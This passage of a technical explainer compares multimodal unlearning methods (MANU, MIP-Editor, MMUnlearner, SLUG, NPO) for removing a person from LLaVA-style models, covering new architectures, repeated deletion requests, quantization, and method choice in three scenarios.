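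None of this affects copies outside the company. If it has already published the vanilla weights, people who downloaded them can keep using them.

### Moving to another architecture

Many recent language models, including LLaVA's, use gated feed-forward blocks:

$$\mathrm{FF}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot W_{\text{up}}h\right)$$

A neuron's activation is the product of the two values in the brackets, its gate value and its up value. If MANU's code recorded only the gate value, a neuron with a gate value of 2 and an up value of 0 would look active while contributing nothing. LLaVA's vision encoder has no gates, so the code has to handle neurons with and without them. The encoder's neurons also have biases, which are constants added to their inputs, so setting only a neuron's incoming weights to zero would leave it with a constant output.

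Relearning also depends on which weights the code sets to zero. If it zeroes only the outgoing column, the neuron still responds to Clara, and further training can rebuild the column. Zeroing all three sets of weights in a gated neuron makes every gradient for that neuron zero, so ordinary training can't restore it. MIP-Editor trains its neurons after pruning them, so it can't zero all three sets.

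A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feed-forward block with several, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. With eight experts per layer, each the size of LLaVA's blocks, the language model would have 2.8 million neurons, and the separate path search would take 56 million passes per question. Neuron scores also become less reliable, because if no retain-set token reaches an expert, MANU divides by almost zero and can rank that expert's neurons at the top, although they may matter for people outside the retain set. MMUnlearner has the same problem with gradients. MMUnlearner's score arrays must also cover every expert, even those a given token doesn't use. For a model with a trillion weights, each array would take 4 TB, and full training with Adam would take 16 TB.

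Loss-based training needs no new scoring rule for such a model. But it could train the router to send Clara's photo to different experts without changing the ones that store her profession. A developer should therefore also test the model with its original routing.

Some models have no separate vision encoder and feed pieces of the image almost directly into the language model. Loss-based training and MMUnlearner's mask still work on these models. MANU can still compare questions with and without images, but it has only one set of neurons to score. MIP-Editor's two paths would run through the same layers, so it would need a rule for neurons on both. In LLaVA, SLUG edits the vision encoder, which these models lack. The language model also can't be frozen to protect text answers, because the same layers process the images.

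Only SLUG needs the vision encoder to have a matching text encoder, which is probably why it failed on Qwen2.5-VL. For a model without one, SLUG would need a different forget loss and new tests to choose the layer.

Even methods that run unchanged on a new model need new settings. Huo and colleagues halved the learning rate and the batch size when they moved from LLaVA to Qwen2-VL. With the same threshold of 1, the mask selected a larger share of weights in Qwen2-VL. They suggest that Qwen2-VL's features are more robust and therefore need larger changes.

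The original papers on the four located methods, and the later comparison by Lin and colleagues, used vision-language models released between 2023 and early 2025, so their results are weak evidence about open-weight models from 2026. Sarwar and colleagues similarly note that most studies in the field cover only a few base models.

### Repeated requests

Most tests remove all the people to be forgotten at once, but real deletion requests arrive over months. Sarwar and colleagues cite evidence that forgetting and general performance drift as deletions accumulate in multimodal language models. They also cite studies of image generators in which forgotten concepts returned after later training.

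Tests with larger forget sets give some idea of the damage. This table, calculated from the results in the MANU paper, shows how many points of accuracy LLaVA lost on multiple-choice questions about real celebrities.

| Method | 25 people to forget | 50 people | 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.2 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Gradient difference | 5.3 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| KL minimisation | 6.2 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
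| NPO | 2.3 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| MANU | 2.2 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The damage from gradient ascent nearly doubled as the forget set grew, while NPO and MANU did little harm at any size. Two reruns suggest that MANU also removed little, which would make its result less impressive. In the MIP-Editor paper, KL minimisation failed more abruptly. LLaVA's image accuracy on the retain set fell from about 52% to 38% with 25 people to forget, 33% with 50 and 9% with 75. The number of epochs stayed the same, so more people probably meant more training steps with a loss that has no lower bound. Settings that work for a small group can therefore ruin the model with a larger one.

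Several separate edits could do more damage than one large edit. In a test with 50 people to forget, MANU lowered LLaVA's accuracy on the retain set by 1.8 points. If twelve monthly edits each had the same effect, accuracy would fall from 46.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Real losses may not add up linearly, but pruning another 2% of neurons every month would eventually remove many that the model needs.

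The alternative is to start again from the vanilla model each month and remove everyone who has asked so far. With ten requests a month, this means 780 removals over the year instead of 120. At 14 questions per person, two epochs and the assumed speed, the extra passes over the forget set take only about half an hour in total. The obstacle is that the company has to keep the vanilla model and the data of everyone it promised to forget.

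Both scoring methods allow a useful shortcut if the company does keep the vanilla model. MANU's totals are sums over examples, so a developer can store them for each person (about 11 MB) and combine them for any list of people without running the model again. For MMUnlearner, the preserved set is everything outside the target set. If $A$ is the full set of $n$ questions and $T$ contains the $n_T$ target questions, then

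$$F_i(P) = \frac{n\,F_i(A) - n_T\,F_i(T)}{n - n_T}$$

Storing $F(A)$ takes 28 GB, but once it is saved, a request from one person needs gradients for seven image questions instead of all 7,000. This reduction follows from the definition of the mask. The saved $F(A)$ can be reused only while the model's weights stay the same.

SLUG's changes are easy to combine, since each is a step along a gradient from the original model. But LLaVA's vision encoder has only 144 large matrices in its transformer layers. After 120 requests, the edits could cover much of the encoder or be concentrated in a few matrices, so the method would lose its main advantage. Cai and colleagues' largest combined test used CLIP and covered six people.

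### Storing the model at lower precision

Developers often compress a model before releasing it. LLaVA takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, 7 GB at eight bits and 3.5 GB at four. This compression rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values, which can undo small changes to the weights.

Suppose a group of weights ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. With eight bits, the possible values are about 0.0008 apart, so a change of 0.001 always alters the stored weight. With four bits, they are about 0.013 apart, and the same change alters only about one weight in 13. The other 12 round to the same values as in the compressed vanilla model. The knowledge may still be gone, because the one altered weight moves 13 times as far as intended, which keeps the average change about the same. But the edit becomes much less precise, so developers have to measure its effect.

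*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that loading unlearned text models at lower precision significantly weakened the forgetting. Cai and colleagues, who cite that paper, got more encouraging results when they used SLUG to edit Stable Diffusion at 16 bits and then loaded it at eight. But they show only example images from an image generator, which are weak evidence about LLaVA or four-bit storage.

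Pruning should survive quantization better, because common formats can store zero exactly. Rounding could still change the remaining neurons' weights enough to affect what the model reveals. With any method, the developer should run the forgetting and retention tests on each compressed version before release.

### Choosing a method in three situations

Suppose Clara's request is the only one and the company has to act quickly. If her data entered the model through fine-tuning, the company should repeat the fine-tuning without it. If her data was in the original training set and the model runs on the company's servers, the company can block answers about her immediately while it works on the weights. Her request concerns only photos, so MMUnlearner is a reasonable choice if two 80 GB GPUs are available. SLUG needs less compute, but it suits only a model with a largely unchanged CLIP encoder,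 and the company would have to check how well the edited model recognises other people.

A single request also gives MMUnlearner little data for its mask. Suppose a weight matters 20% less for Clara's photos than for everything else, so the mask should protect it. If gradients vary like independent draws from a normal distribution, a mask based on seven questions would wrongly leave that weight trainable 27% of the time, compared with about 1% for 175 questions. More photos of Clara and differently worded questions would help, though less than the same number of questions about different people.

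If the company receives ten requests a month for a year, it should process them in monthly batches where legal deadlines allow. Rebuilding from the vanilla model each time avoids stacking edits, and reusing the stored scores reduces the compute needed to repeat MMUnlearner. If the company can't lawfully keep the vanilla model and the deleted people's data, it has to edit the current model. NPO with a retain term is then a cautious choice, because its updates shrink as the model forgets. Either way, the company should retest every earlier deletion after each update, which takes only 1,680 answers for 120 people with 14 questions each.

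If the model family changes every few months, the company will have to rerun the search that MANU, MIP-Editor, MMUnlearner and SLUG use to choose neurons or weights, because neuron 5,000 in layer 12 of one model has no counterpart in a model trained separately. The company should first remove the data from the training set of the next model, which then needs no unlearning for those people. For models already in training or taken from another developer, loss-based unlearning with adapters needs the least new code. The company can reuse the questions, photos and retention tests for each new model, but has to retune the learning rate and number of epochs. A mask like MMUnlearner's is worth adding if the adapters damage too much other knowledge and the company has enough memory.
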